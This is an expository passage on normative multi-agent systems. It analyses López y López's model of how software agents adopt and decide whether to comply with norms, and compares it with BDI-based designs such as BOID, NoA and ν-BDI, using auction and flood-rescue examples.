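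The last four reasons apply only while the agent has a reason to stay in the society. They do not involve comparing the new norm with the goals it would hinder. An agent that receives an order from a legitimate authority therefore considers whether it still wants to be a member rather than whether the order is worth obeying.

### Tests for refusing a norm

An alternative is to start from the reasons for turning a norm down. *Autonomous Norm-Acceptance*, which Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum presented in 1998, belongs to a group of works that take this approach. As López y López summarises them, an agent should reject a norm in any of six cases:

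- The issuer is not an authority.
- The norm lies outside the authority's competence.
- The addressees are not under the authority's control.
- The authority issued the norm in the wrong context.
- The authority issued it to serve its own interests.
- The authority did not intend it to benefit the group.

The first four tests concern the issuer's position and partly overlap with López y López's own conditions. She leaves out the last two, which concern the issuer's motives. She objects that motives are hard to recognise, which is a serious difficulty in an open society, and that many acceptable norms would fail these tests. She imagines a businessman who founds a company to make a profit and issues most of its norms for that purpose. His employees adopt them anyway, for as long as they want to keep their jobs. She concludes that what matters is a balance between the interests of those who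 issue norms and those who must follow them.

Suppose the auction house requires every buyer to use a delivery firm that it owns and that charges twice the usual price. The agent should refuse according to the motive tests, but according to López y López's conditions it should adopt the norm if it still has a reason to remain a member, and many agents would.

Her first objection is weaker than it looks here, because a norm in her model can name its beneficiaries, so an agent can often see who gains without guessing at motives. If the house is the only named beneficiary of the delivery norm, the agent has some evidence that the norm is self-serving. This evidence is not conclusive, because the house may leave out other beneficiaries or list some that gain nothing. Her second objection is stronger, because a bidder that refused every norm the house profited from could hardly take part in a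 commercial auction.

### The limits of an authority's competence

López y López agrees in particular with one of the six tests, that an agent should not accept orders outside an authority's competence. She distinguishes having power from being able to exercise it in a given situation, and argues that an agent that understands this difference can recognise abuse.

Before an agent accepts a punishment, it checks that it has violated the norm, that the agent imposing the punishment is a defender of that norm, and that the norm lists the punishment. If the norm for late payment lists suspension from one auction but no fine, a late payer can accept the suspension and refuse a demand for a further 500 euros. A similar check applies to rewards, so an agent that owes a carrier a 20-euro bonus need not pay 30.

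The formula for orders, however, is much looser. It gives an agent legal power over another if both belong to the same society and one of its norms entitles the first to legislate. The formula doesn't mention the subject of the order, so an agent that relied on it alone could not distinguish an order to collect lots within a week from an order to hand over its owner's accounts. López y López clearly wants agents to refuse the second, but a programmer would have to make that possible, for instance by listing the subjects on which the house may legislate and having the agent check each new norm against the list.

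### What a member can still refuse

Members have much less freedom within an authority's competence. López y López writes that they cannot ignore any order from an authority, at least until they leave its domain by moving to another society. She also writes that autonomous agents can decide at any time to ignore such powers and leave. The two statements are compatible if members can reject an authority's norm only by giving up membership.

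The claim that norms preserve autonomy depends partly on agents choosing separately whether to join a society and whether to adopt its norms. This claim is weaker when an authority issues the norms, because joining the society then includes adopting them. A bidder, for example, must accept both the payment norm and the delivery norm or leave the auction.

An agent that adopts a norm accepts that the norm applies to it, but can still choose whether to comply. A member that dislikes the delivery norm may hire its own van and take the punishment. This is worse for the agent than refusing to adopt the norm, because it becomes an offender against a norm that would not otherwise have bound it.

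There is a good case for making agents accept all of a society's norms or none. In an auction, a seller can rely on payment only if the payment norm binds every bidder, whatever each thinks of it. If members could choose, each would be tempted to keep the norms that benefit it and drop those that burden it, and the contributions that attracted members would disappear. A union or a sports league can make the same argument to a member who wants to follow only some of its rules.

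An authority can abuse this arrangement, though, by attaching an unpopular norm to a valuable membership, as the monopoly auction house could with its fees.

A more surprising problem is that López y López and colleagues call adoption autonomous if an agent has any reason to stay, even if that reason is coercion. Suppose a rival threatens to ruin the firm's reputation if its agent leaves the auction. The agent stays and adopts the house's next norm. Under the formula, this adoption is autonomous, although the agent stayed only because of the threat. This is consistent with their basic idea of autonomy, since the agent has weighed its own goals, but the agent is not a voluntary member in any ordinary sense. Removing coercion from the list of reasons would bring the definition closer to ordinary usage but would leave the threatened agent's behaviour unexplained.

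### The gang of robbers

López y López uses the example of a gang of armed robbers to show that followers may accept a norm for different reasons from the leader's. The members recognise the leader as powerful enough to give orders, even though he does not divide the loot equally. The example also shows that her conditions do not test whether the leader's authority is legitimate.

Suppose a gang leader orders a member to drive the getaway car on Friday. The order is addressed to the driver and is new to him, and the gang's rules let the leader give it. The driver values his share of the loot at 8 and staying out of prison at 6, so he has a reason to remain in the gang. The order meets all the conditions for adoption, just as a new rule from the auction house does when a bidder accepts it.

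The model's terms do not help to separate the two cases. López y López calls coercive power "illegal" when no norm entitles an agent to use it. By this definition, the gang has illegal power over the cashier it threatens, because the cashier belongs to no society that gives the gang that right. The gang's leader may have legal power over the driver, because the gang's norms grant it. She also defines authority as power that norms assign and that all members of a society accept as legitimate. A leader whom every robber accepts would have authority, since the definition does not require the cashier's acceptance. López y López and colleagues require that pressure on members be socially accepted rather than arbitrary, but a gang can meet this requirement if it has settled and accepted punishments for those who talk to the police.

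The motive tests also fail to separate acceptable orders from unacceptable ones. They rule out self-serving orders from both the gang leader and the businessman, while López y López's conditions allow both. Most people would say that only the businessman may give such orders, largely because the gang exists to harm people who never agreed to its rules.

An agent could take account of outsiders if it also belonged to a wider society whose norms protected them, which López y López's model allows. The driver would then have adopted a norm against robbery as well as the order to drive the car. But as with the lawnmower, the model doesn't rank norms, so which one he followed would depend on the importance of his own goals.

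## How an agent decides whether to comply

An agent that has adopted a norm may still decide not to comply with it. For example, a bidder accepts that the payment norm applies to it when it joins an auction, but decides whether to pay only after it has won something. Luck and colleagues devoted a 2002 paper to this decision and proposed a set of strategies for making it. López y López's thesis, completed a year later, describes nine strategies and combines them into a single procedure.

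She sees no obvious reason for a self-interested agent to comply. A norm may clash with the agent's goals, and processing even a harmless norm takes computation. Agents that do comply may do so for different reasons, so her procedure separates the choice of strategy from everything else. A programmer can replace an obedient strategy with a rebellious one without rewriting the rest of the agent.

### Four steps

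The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It selects its active norms, which are the norms that it has adopted and whose context matches its current beliefs.
2. It divides them into conflicting and non-conflicting norms. A norm is conflicting if fulfilling it would hinder at least one of the agent's current goals.
3. It applies a strategy to each group. The norms it decides to fulfil become "intended" norms, and the others become "rejected" norms.
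4. It updates its goals to match these decisions.

The payment norm conflicts with the goals of a winning firm that wants to keep its cash, but not with those of a winner that has plenty of money and no goal of saving it. An agent can also treat conflicting and non-conflicting norms differently, for example by obeying every norm that doesn't conflict with its goals and being more selective about the rest.

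An agent selects the active norms based on its beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose the message announcing the result of the sale never reaches the winner. The agent does not believe that it has won, so the payment norm never becomes active, and the agent fails to pay without ever deciding whether to comply. The auction house cannot tell this from a deliberate refusal because it cannot see the agent's beliefs.

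### Strategies that ignore the agent's goals

Agents that use one of the four simple strategies look at the norm, if they look at anything, but not at their own goals:

- A social agent complies with every norm.
- A rebellious agent rejects every norm.
- A fearful agent complies if the norm lists any punishment.
- A greedy agent complies if the norm lists any reward.

A social agent collects every reward and is never punished, but it may have to give up many of its goals. A rebellious agent keeps the goals that compliance would have hindered but loses those that the punishments hinder.

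The fearful and greedy strategies can lead to odd decisions because the agent ignores whether the punishment or reward matters to it. Suppose a firm has won lot 12 and will never bid again. A fearful agent pays to avoid a suspension that would make no difference to the firm. A greedy agent refuses to pay under the original norm, which offers no reward, but pays once the house promises 10 euros off the next fee, even though the firm will never owe another fee.

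These strategies still have practical advantages. The programmer does not have to work out the agent's motivations, and an agent that knows a bidder's strategy can predict from the text of the norm what the bidder will do.

### Weighing the norm against the agent's goals

The two motivated strategies take the agent's goals into account. In López y López's example, paying taxes would prevent an agent from taking a holiday abroad, which is one of its goals. A careless agent weighs only the tax against the holiday. A cautious one also considers that it may have to pay a fine on top of the tax, which could hinder other plans.

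An agent that follows the pressured strategy complies only to protect its goals from punishment. If the norm is conflicting, it complies when

importance(goals that the punishments hinder) > importance(goals that compliance hinders)

An agent that follows the opportunistic strategy complies only for the sake of rewards. If the norm is conflicting, it complies when

importance(goals that the rewards benefit) > importance(goals that compliance hinders)

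If a norm is non-conflicting, complying with it hinders none of the agent's goals, so the agent does not need to compare their importance. A pressured agent complies if the punishments hinder any of its goals, and an opportunistic agent complies if the rewards benefit any of its goals.

Suppose a firm's agent has won lot 12 for 1,000 euros, but the lease on the new office has since fallen through and it no longer wants the lot. The house offers prompt payers the 10-euro discount and suspends non-payers from the next auction. The agent has four goals:

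| Goal | Importance | Effect of the payment norm |
|---|---|---|
| buying printers at the next auction | 7 | suspension hinders it |
| keeping cash in the bank | 5 | payment hinders it |
| spending less on auction fees | 3 | the discount benefits it |
| selling its old desks | 2 | none |

A pressured agent compares 7 with 5 and pays, while an opportunistic agent compares 3 with 5 and refuses. If a supplier then lends the firm a printer and the importance of buying printers drops from 7 to 4, the pressured agent compares 4 with 5 and also refuses.

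If the importance of the printers fell to exactly 5, the two sides would be equal. In the later restatement by López y López and colleagues, a pressured agent rejects the norm in this case according to the formula, but the diagram of the strategy allows either decision, so a programmer has to choose one.

The comparison also omits a common reason to pay, because it counts the goals that payment hinders but not those it serves. If the winner still wanted the equipment in lot 12, getting it by paying might matter more to the winner than avoiding suspension. The designer can correct this by listing delivery of the lot as a reward, since the seller's duty to hand it over begins when the buyer pays.

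Pressured agents can also do harm for no benefit. Suppose that neither paying nor being suspended for not paying would hinder any of a wealthy firm's goals. According to López y López, it makes no sense for a pressured agent to comply in such a case, so the firm refuses to pay and the seller loses a sale worth 1,000 euros.

### The selfish agent

López y López defines a selfish agent by combining the pressured and opportunistic strategies. She describes it in words as an agent that fulfils a norm only when a punishment threatens one of its interests or a reward benefits one. By this description, the winner with the original importances of 7, 5 and 3 should pay, because the threat of suspension is reason enough.

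Her formulas lead to a different result because they join the conditions with "and". To comply with a conflicting norm, the agent must meet both the pressured and the opportunistic condition for complying, and to reject the norm, it must meet both conditions for rejecting. The winner meets the pressured condition for complying, since 7 is greater than 5, and the opportunistic condition for rejecting, since 3 is less than 5. It meets only one of the two conditions for each choice, so the formulas don't determine whether it complies.

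According to a remark in the thesis's chapter on experiments, agents reject norms in all cases not described, which could settle the matter. But the winner would then refuse to pay, which is hardly selfish, because it would lose a goal of importance 7 to protect one of importance 5.

López y López probably uses "and" here to list the things an agent does, rather than to state conditions that must all be true at once. She also uses it to join an agent's treatment of conflicting norms to its treatment of non-conflicting norms. No norm can be both, so under a strict reading even the social agent could never comply with anything.

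A programmer can follow her description in words by letting the agent comply if either condition for complying is met, and reject only if both conditions for rejecting are met. The table compares the two readings when payment hinders a goal of importance 5:

| Suspension hinders a goal of importance | Discount benefits a goal of importance | Joined with "and" | As described in words |
|---|---|---|---|
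| 7 | 6 | pays | pays |
| 7 | 3 | undecided | pays |
| 4 | 6 | undecided | pays |
| 4 | 3 | refuses | refuses |

Even with this correction, the agent compares each incentive with the cost separately. In the last row, neither 4 nor 3 exceeds 5, so the agent refuses, although the two incentives together might have persuaded it. When the gains and losses were in euros, the agent could add the reward to the effect of the sanction. Adding them here would require importance values that measure amounts, but López y López needs these values only to rank goals.

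Her framework permits many other combinations. A "social-selfish" agent complies with every non-conflicting norm and treats conflicting norms as a selfish agent would. If the wealthy firm's agent were social-selfish, it would pay the seller, because payment hinders none of its goals. Another agent might be social about non-conflicting norms and rebellious about conflicting ones, so it would obey only the norms that don't hinder its goals. An agent cannot be social and rebellious about the same group of norms. It could in principle comply only with the norms that conflict with its goals, but López y López dismisses this combination as nonsensical.

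### Following other agents

In the three influenced strategies, an agent bases its decision on what other agents have done, so it needs to observe the society and record which agents have fulfilled or violated their norms.

An agent that uses simple imitation complies with a norm if another addressee has complied, and violates it if another addressee has violated it. López y López suggests this strategy for agents in unfamiliar surroundings that have no other basis for deciding, such as a newcomer to the auction. But if 19 winners have paid and one has not, the newcomer has a precedent for either choice. She also mentions a refinement, doing what most addressees have done, which solves this problem. The newcomer then pays, but it would refuse if 11 of the 20 winners had not paid. A society of such agents would therefore tend to preserve bad habits as well as good ones.

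Reasoned imitation also takes into account what happened to the other agents afterwards:

| What the agent has observed | What it does |
|---|---|
| an addressee complied and received the reward | complies |
| an addressee complied and received no reward | rejects the norm |
| an addressee violated the norm and suffered the punishment | complies |
| an addressee violated the norm and went unpunished | rejects the norm |

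Under this strategy, how defenders respond to one violation can affect whether other agents comply. If the auction house overlooks a missed payment because the winner is a good customer, every bidder that notices has a reason not to pay.

López y López warns that reasoned imitation works only for norms with explicit punishments and rewards. The original payment norm has no reward, so an imitating agent would see that every winner that pays goes unrewarded and take this as a reason not to pay.

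The formula for reasoned imitation, like the one for the selfish agent, joins its conditions with "and", so an agent complies only if it has observed both an addressee that complied and received the reward and an offender that was punished. In an auction where every winner has paid and received the discount, there has been no offender to observe, so the agent cannot meet the condition for complying. If it rejects norms in cases that the rules do not cover, it becomes the first offender.

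An agent that uses the reciprocation strategy looks at how the norm's beneficiaries have behaved towards it. Suppose the seller of lot 12 once sold the firm some chairs. The agent now pays for lot 12 if the seller delivered the chairs as the norms required, and refuses if the seller kept the money and delivered nothing.

López y López considers reciprocation suitable for norms that have no defender, because the agents themselves reward or punish one another's past conduct. She considers it less suitable for laws and other norms that apply to large groups, since it may be unclear who benefits from such norms.

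In an open society, however, an agent often deals with strangers. A seller that is new to the auction has neither helped nor harmed the winner, so the winner meets neither the condition for complying nor the condition for rejecting. If agents reject the norm by default in such cases, two strangers that both reciprocate can never begin to cooperate. A programmer could avoid this by having the agent comply the first time it deals with a stranger.

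### Updating the agent's goals

Once the agent has sorted its active norms into intended and rejected ones, it changes its goals by the same rule whatever strategy it used:

new goals = (current goals + normative goals of intended norms) − (goals hindered by compliance + goals met by rewards + goals hindered by punishments)

The agent considers the effects of compliance and rewards only for the norms it intends, and the effects of punishments only for the norms it rejects. With the original importances, the winner of lot 12 would update its goals as follows:

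| Goal | If the agent pays | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| the seller has the price by the end of the third day | added | not added |
| buying printers at the next auction (7) | kept | removed |
| keeping cash in the bank (5) | removed | kept |
| spending less on auction fees (3) | removed | kept |
| selling its old desks (2) | kept | kept |

If the agent pays, it drops the goal of keeping its cash, because it can't both pay the money and keep it. It also drops the goal of spending less on fees, because the auction house's discount achieves that goal. The rule removes both goals, even though the agent has abandoned the first and satisfied the second.

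The rule assumes that anything affecting a goal either fully achieves it or fully blocks it, which is too crude for many cases. A 10-euro discount helps the agent spend less on fees, but the agent could still look for an auction with lower fees. If the house suspends the agent, the agent can still buy printers in a shop. López y López removes the goals that compliance hinders on the ground that the agent can no longer achieve them, but a firm that pays 1,000 euros may have 50,000 euros left that it wants to keep, and it can still do so.

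The procedure in the thesis also has difficulty with norms that are excused by an exception. If the seller withdraws the lot, for example, the winner need not pay and nobody should punish it. But the agent adds the excused norm to its rejected norms, and the rule then removes the goals that the norm's punishments would hinder. The winner would give up buying printers at the next auction although it had done nothing wrong. López y López and colleagues avoid this in their later description of the procedure by excluding excused norms from the active ones.

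The procedure also does not let an agent change its mind after deciding to pay. Suppose the winner decides on the first day to pay, and on the second day it learns that a large customer has defaulted. The importance of keeping cash rises from 5 to 9, so a pressured agent that compared the goals again would refuse. But under the formal conditions in the thesis, an agent cannot reject a norm it has already decided to fulfil. The programmer would have to add a way for the agent to withdraw its decision when the importance of its goals changes.

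### Norms that conflict with one another

López y López wants agents to deliberate about norms partly because one norm may conflict with another. But her definition of a conflicting norm covers only conflicts with the agent's current goals.

Suppose an agent has 1,500 euros and no goal of saving money. It has won lot 12 for 1,000 euros and lot 14 for 900 euros, and it wants to buy printers at the next auction. Neither payment alone hinders any of its goals. If the agent is pressured and considers both payment norms before it updates its goals, it decides to comply with both. It then has the goals of making both payments but not enough money to achieve them.

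The agent can detect the conflict by updating its goals after each decision. Once paying for lot 12 is one of its goals, paying for lot 14 would hinder that goal, so the second norm is conflicting. The agent then needs an importance value for the first payment. A reasonable value would be 7, the importance of its printer goal, which suspension would hinder. Failing to pay for lot 14 would hinder the same goal, so the agent compares 7 with 7. If it rejects norms when the values tie, it pays only for lot 12.

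But the auction house then suspends it for not paying for lot 14, so paying for lot 12 has not protected the printers. To foresee this, the agent would have to compare combinations of decisions instead of considering one norm at a time, and ten active norms give 1,024 combinations.

### If punishment is uncertain

López y López's simplifying assumption that punishments and rewards always follow affects two parts of the procedure.

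It affects the choice of norms because a pressured agent gives an uncertain punishment the full importance of the goal it would hinder. If the importances measured amounts, the agent could multiply the 7 for the printers by the probability of suspension, and would pay only if that probability were greater than 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

The simplification also affects the update, because an agent drops its goal of buying printers at the next auction as soon as it decides not to pay. If the house never discovers the missed payment, the agent still stays away and so punishes itself. It would do better to wait until the house suspended it before dropping the goal.

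To deal with uncertainty, agents could combine two of the strategies. An agent that uses reasoned imitation already records whether offenders are punished, but under the formulas a single case is enough to influence it. If it counted the cases, it could estimate the probability of punishment. For example, after observing ten missed payments and four suspensions, a pressured agent could put the probability at 40 per cent and compare 2.8 with 5.

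### Accepting the punishment

An agent in this model can violate a norm but cannot resist the punishment. López y López requires that none of the agent's goals hinder the punishment for a norm it has rejected. An auction winner that does not pay therefore cannot keep planning to buy printers at the next auction, for instance by registering under another name. She presents this as part of membership in a society, whose members understand that they must accept the consequences of their decisions.

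An agent that violates a norm must accept the punishments the norm lists. This limits its autonomy, because it can weigh its goals when deciding whether to comply but not when it faces punishment. It can still refuse a punishment that the norm does not list.

How much freedom the agent loses depends on who carries out the punishment. The auction house can suspend a bidder on its own by striking it off the list, so an agent that drops its goal of buying printers there is only being realistic. A fine is different if the agent has to transfer the money itself. An agent that refused to pay for lot 12 because it wanted to keep its cash may have the same reason to refuse the fine, but the model does not let it weigh keeping the cash against paying the fine.

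López y López's account of norm adoption offers a way to remove this limit. In that account, a defender's demand for punishment is one reason an agent may adopt a new norm, and agents can violate norms they have adopted. Suppose the winner received a fine as a norm requiring it to pay 200 euros by Friday. The agent could take this norm through the same four steps and reject it. The house would then need another punishment for agents that refuse to pay fines, and the agent could refuse that one too.

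Requiring agents to accept punishment prevents this regress, but in an open society the auction house cannot make firms build their agents that way. A firm whose agent ignores fines keeps its money. The house therefore does better to rely on sanctions that don't need the offender's cooperation, such as suspending a bidder or keeping a deposit already paid.

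## Other early models of agents that reason about norms

In López y López's model, a norm changes an agent's goals only after the agent has adopted it, found that it applies and used a strategy to decide whether to comply. Other researchers of the time let norms enter an agent's reasoning at different points. A norm might be an event the agent reacts to, a motive that competes with its desires, or a label on its plans. Where a norm enters the agent's reasoning affects how the agent can come to disobey it.

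### The belief-desire-intention design

Many of these models extend the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design. A BDI agent's beliefs are its picture of the world, its desires are the states of affairs it might want to bring about, and its intentions are the courses of action it has committed itself to. It also has a library of ready-made plans. According to Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, each plan consists of an event that triggers it, a condition under which it applies and a series of steps. A BDI agent that won lot 12 might proceed as follows:

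1. The auction house's message arrives. The agent adds the belief that it has won, and this change joins a queue of events.
2. The agent takes the event from the queue and looks for plans that the event triggers and whose conditions are true. It finds two, paying from its own account and borrowing from its parent company.
3. It chooses to pay from its account, and this plan becomes an intention.
4. It carries out the first step, checks for new events, and drops any intention that it has achieved or can no longer achieve.

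The cycle lets an agent respond to changes while it pursues long-term aims, but it does not include norms. This agent pays because its programmer wrote plans for paying. If the programmer had left them out, the agent would not pay and would not detect that it had broken a rule.

### Norms that an agent can know and still break

*Deliberative Normative Agents* (Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues, 2000) proposed an architecture for building norm-autonomous agents, which Castelfranchi and Dignum had already helped to describe. The architecture makes a norm an explicit object in the agent's reasoning, separate from its goals and plans. The agent can tell others about a norm, adopt it and deliberately violate it.

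An agent that has only a plan for paying cannot explain to a newcomer why winners pay. If the auction house extends the deadline to five days, the agent has no record of the old deadline to correct. It also cannot decide not to pay, so any failure to pay is a malfunction.

In *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents*, Dignum, Morley and colleagues give two reasons against building norms into an agent's code. A norm may become obsolete when circumstances change, and the agent may meet agents from other systems that follow different norms. If the norms were in the code, a firm that buys from two auction houses, one with a three-day deadline and one with a five-day deadline, would need two versions of its agent.

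An agent with an explicit norm still needs a way to decide what to do when the norm conflicts with one of its goals. Later models differ mainly in how they resolve that conflict.

### Obligations as events

Dignum, Morley and their co-authors use "norm" to mean behaviour that benefits the group and carries no direct punishment, which is close to López y López's social codes. They use "obligation" to mean a rule with a specified punishment, such as the auction's payment rule.

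They illustrate the difference with an office where everyone starts work at nine. If people arrive then only because they have just taken their children to school, the pattern is merely a fact. It becomes a norm when they regard nine o'clock as the standard and keep to it during the school holidays too. Someone who always arrives at ten is not fined but may slowly lose status. If the organisation makes nine o'clock a rule and cuts the pay of anyone who is late more than three times, the employees have an obligation.

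Both kinds of rule enter the BDI cycle through the event queue. When the condition of an obligation becomes true, the agent adds a "deontic event" to the queue, alongside external events. For example, when the winner of lot 12 comes to believe that it has won, it adds the event "obliged to pay the seller". The agent then looks for plans that this event triggers, as it would for any other event.

An obligation therefore prompts an agent to respond but doesn't determine how. The obvious plan is to pay, but a programmer can also write a plan for evading the obligation. Dignum and colleagues mention an unscrupulous agent that leaves the country. They reject the simpler idea of using norms to filter the agent's possible goals, because an agent with such a filter would obey whenever it could, without ever deciding to obey.

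When rules conflict, the agent ranks possible states of the world. For norms, it ranks them by social benefit, and for obligations, by how severe the punishment would be. This helps when an agent has 1,500 euros but owes 1,000 to one seller and 900 to another, a case that López y López's procedure handles badly. If the penalty is 100 euros for not paying the first seller and 250 for not paying the second, an agent that compares the punishments pays the second.

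The rankings are less helpful when a norm conflicts with an obligation. In one example from Dignum and colleagues, an academic is expected to attend the weekly seminar but has an obligation to make a telephone call at the same time. One ranking is based on the benefit to the department and the other on the punishment for missing the call, and the two have no common scale. They acknowledge that their approach to such conflicts is not a complete solution.

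Their account of why agents keep obligations goes beyond weighing the payment against the punishment. They observe that a decent society seems to have a norm that people should fulfil their obligations. An agent may therefore have two separate reasons to pay, respect for that norm and fear of punishment, and either may be enough. If an agent's firm will never bid again, suspension cannot deter it, but it would still pay if it accepted the norm.

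Some norms even concern an agent's intentions. Suppose Al is obliged to do a task for Bob, and a norm says that he should tell Bob if he does not intend to do it. The norm requires nothing of Al until he decides against the task, but the prospect of having to tell Bob can affect that decision, because a reputation for unreliability may harm Al much more than skipping a trivial task would. Under a similar norm in the auction, a winner that decided not to pay would have to tell the seller at once, so that the seller could offer the lot to someone else. The norm would reduce the harm from a violation without preventing the violation itself, and it would work only for agents that can represent their own intentions.

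A later paper, *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals* by Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, represents desires, obligations and norms separately from goals. A desire to keep the cash and an obligation to pay are then possible sources of goals, but not yet goals themselves.

### Ranking obligations against desires

BOID, which Broersen, Dastani and colleagues introduced in 2001, is built around the competition between an agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, which give the model its name. Each is a component containing rules of the form "if this is so, then that", and rules in different components can contradict one another. The agent resolves contradictions by giving some components priority over others. In *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, Dastani and van der Torre (2002) classify agents by how they resolve these conflicts.

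The winner of lot 12 might have these rules:

- Belief: an agent that pays for the lot does not keep its cash, and an agent that keeps its cash does not pay.
- Obligation: if the agent has won the lot, it pays.
- Desire: the agent keeps its cash.

Social and selfish agents both put beliefs first, which makes them realistic. If desires came before beliefs, an agent could conclude that it had money in the bank because it wanted to have some. After beliefs, a social agent puts obligations before desires, while a selfish agent puts desires before obligations. Each agent applies one rule at a time and adds each conclusion to what it already accepts, unless the two contradict each other.

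| Step | Social: beliefs, obligations, desires | Selfish: beliefs, desires, obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | starts from "has won the lot" | starts from "has won the lot" |
| 2 | the obligation adds "pays" | the desire adds "keeps the cash" |
| 3 | a belief adds "does not keep the cash" | a belief adds "does not pay" |
| 4 | the desire contradicts step 3, so the agent discards it | the obligation contradicts step 3, so the agent discards it |

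At step 3 the agent returns to its beliefs to see what its latest conclusion implies. This feedback lets it consider the effects of an action before committing to it.

Adding intentions gives another type of agent, the stubborn agent, which puts intentions before obligations and desires. If it decided last week to spend the same money on a van, it buys the van and neither pays the seller nor keeps its cash. Stubbornness has some value, because an agent that reconsidered its plans whenever a new obligation arrived might never finish anything.

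BOID produces goals and leaves the steps for reaching them to ordinary planning software, as Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) explain in *BOID*, which presents a successor to the design. The agent is therefore still free to choose how it reaches its goals. A social agent must pay, but it can choose whether to use its account or a loan.

The ranking is much cruder than López y López's comparison of importance. A social agent puts every obligation before every desire, and a selfish agent does the opposite, regardless of how important each one is. The names can also be misleading. Suppose the lawnmower has an obligation to avoid lakes and a desire not to hurt anyone, and must either hit the child or enter a lake. The social mower hits the child, and the selfish one swerves into the lake.

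A designer can avoid this by giving each rule its own priority. Meneguzzi and colleagues note that rules in BOID have priorities, although designers usually give all the rules in a component the same one. Individual priorities would also let punishments influence the agent's decisions. The selfish winner above ignores suspension because it has no rule about it. To make suspension matter, the programmer would have to add a belief that non-payers miss the next auction and a desire to attend it, and then rank that desire above the desire for cash.

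Designers find it hard to foresee how a large number of rules will interact. Meneguzzi and colleagues consider BOID conceptually elegant, but they count this difficulty among the reasons it has had little practical use, along with the heavy computation that more expressive rules require and the lack of robust implementations.

### Predicting whether the authority will punish

Guido Boella and Leonardo Lesmo proposed in 2001 that an agent deciding whether to comply with a norm should predict whether the normative authority will punish it. The agent then treats the norm as a prediction about another agent's behaviour.

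The winner gains 40 euros by backing out of the purchase but loses 100 if suspended by the house, so its decision depends on what the house would do. Suppose excluding a regular customer from one auction would cost the house 30 euros in fees, while overlooking the missed payment would cost it 20 euros' worth of sellers' trust. A regular customer that knows this expects the house not to act, so it backs out. Excluding a newcomer would cost the house only 5 euros in fees, so the newcomer expects to be suspended and pays.

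If the probability of punishment were fixed, both bidders would make the same calculation and this difference would not appear. An agent that can predict the house's response treats the probability as the result of a decision and can adjust its estimate to its own case.

López y López considers the chance of being caught too narrow a basis for deciding about norms, because an autonomous agent should decide based on its own goals and motivations. The criticism is fair to the extent that a prediction of being caught cannot explain compliance by itself, because even a bidder that is certain to be suspended for breaking a norm is deterred only if it needs to take part in the next auction.

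However, an agent needs to judge how much a punishment matters as well as predict it. López y López's own model covers only the judgment, since it assumes that punishment always follows a violation. An agent that combined the two approaches would first estimate whether the house will suspend it and then weigh the goals that suspension would hinder.

Agents that use their ability to predict will break norms exactly where enforcement is weak, which harms the society. If the house builds a defender that always suspends non-payers, the regular customer's fees no longer protect it from suspension.

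### Labelling the agent's options

NoA, a normative agent architecture that Martin Kollingbaum and Timothy Norman presented in 2003, uses norms to label the agent's options when it chooses between plans, so the agent can see which plans would violate a norm before selecting one.

Suppose the auction also prohibits bidders from borrowing from one another. The winner of lot 12 has three plans:

| Plan | Norm on payment | Norm on borrowing |
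|---|---|---|
| pay from its account on the second day | complies | complies |
| borrow from a rival and pay on the second day | complies | violates |
| wait for a customer's money and pay on the fifth day | violates | complies |

The labels show that only the first plan breaks no norm, but the agent can still choose any of the three. If the account turns out to be empty, the agent still has two plans and knows what is wrong with each. A program that deleted every violating plan would leave it with no plan, so it would miss the deadline anyway and might never pay.

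Labels of this kind inform the agent but leave the decision to it. They do not rank violations by severity, so the agent needs some other basis for comparing an illicit loan with a late payment, such as the importance of the goals involved.

Meneguzzi and colleagues acknowledge that NoA can check for conflicts between norms, but they object that it cannot accommodate heterogeneous agents. This is a serious drawback in an open society, where firms can write their agents in any language. In the later paper, they add that NoA's developers illustrated it with simple plans for moving toy blocks and reported no tests.

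### Restricting plans no more than necessary

Meneguzzi and colleagues criticise two designs for limiting autonomy more than the norms require. The first is NoA, which they say replaces an agent's goals with the fulfilment of norms. This criticism applies to an agent that has no other reason to act, but not to the labels, which leave the plans in place. The second is a design that Meneguzzi and Luck published in 2009. When an agent accepts a norm in that design, it searches its plan library, suppresses the plans that would violate a prohibition and adds plans for meeting obligations.

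The 2009 design can suppress either every use of a plan or one very specific use, with nothing in between. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and their co-authors show why this is a problem, using the example of software that assists emergency services during a flood. Area 1, one of five areas, is at high risk. The plan is to isolate it, evacuate its people to another area and send emergency staff from a third area, whose number must be higher than that of the evacuation area. Isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe. One norm prohibits evacuating people into an unsafe area, and another requires the staff to come from area 2, 3 or 4.

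The agent can carry out the plan in six ways, and only some of them break a norm. Suppressing the whole plan would remove all six, including one that complies fully. In the new design, which they call ν-BDI, the agent instead simulates each option before it commits itself and counts the norms that the option would fulfil and violate:

utility(option) = value of the goals achieved + (norms fulfilled × reward weight) − (norms violated × penalty weight)

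If every option achieves the same goals, those goals can be left out of the comparison. With both weights set to 1, the options score as follows:

| Option | Evacuate to | Send staff from | Prohibition | Obligation | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | area 2 | area 3 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | area 2 | area 4 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| 3 | area 2 | area 5 | violated | violated | −2 |
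| 4 | area 3 | area 4 | fulfilled | fulfilled | 2 |
| 5 | area 3 | area 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |
| 6 | area 4 | area 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |

The agent chooses option 4, but it can also break a norm to achieve a goal. If option 3 saved enough time to raise the value of the agent's goals by 5, the option's utility would be 3, and the agent would choose it even though it violates both norms. Meneguzzi and colleagues want this flexibility for emergencies, such as when a rescue vehicle breaks a traffic norm to reach a critically ill survivor.

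The remedy answers the objection, because the norms now make particular options more or less attractive without removing any. However, the simple version of the formula counts violations without accounting for how serious they are. If area 3 also floods, options 2, 3 and 6 remain. Options 2 and 6 both score 0, although one moves people into an unsafe area and the other only brings staff from too far away. The designer would need a separate weight for each norm.

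How much autonomy the design preserves also depends on who sets the weights. If the programmer gives no value to goals or to fulfilled norms, every option that violates a norm has a negative utility. The programmer can then have the agent discard such options, so that it never knowingly breaks a norm. Meneguzzi and colleagues point out that an agent configured this way has no choice, although the same architecture can also produce an agent that weighs its norms. In López y López's model, a single overwhelming motivation could likewise produce an agent that only obeys.

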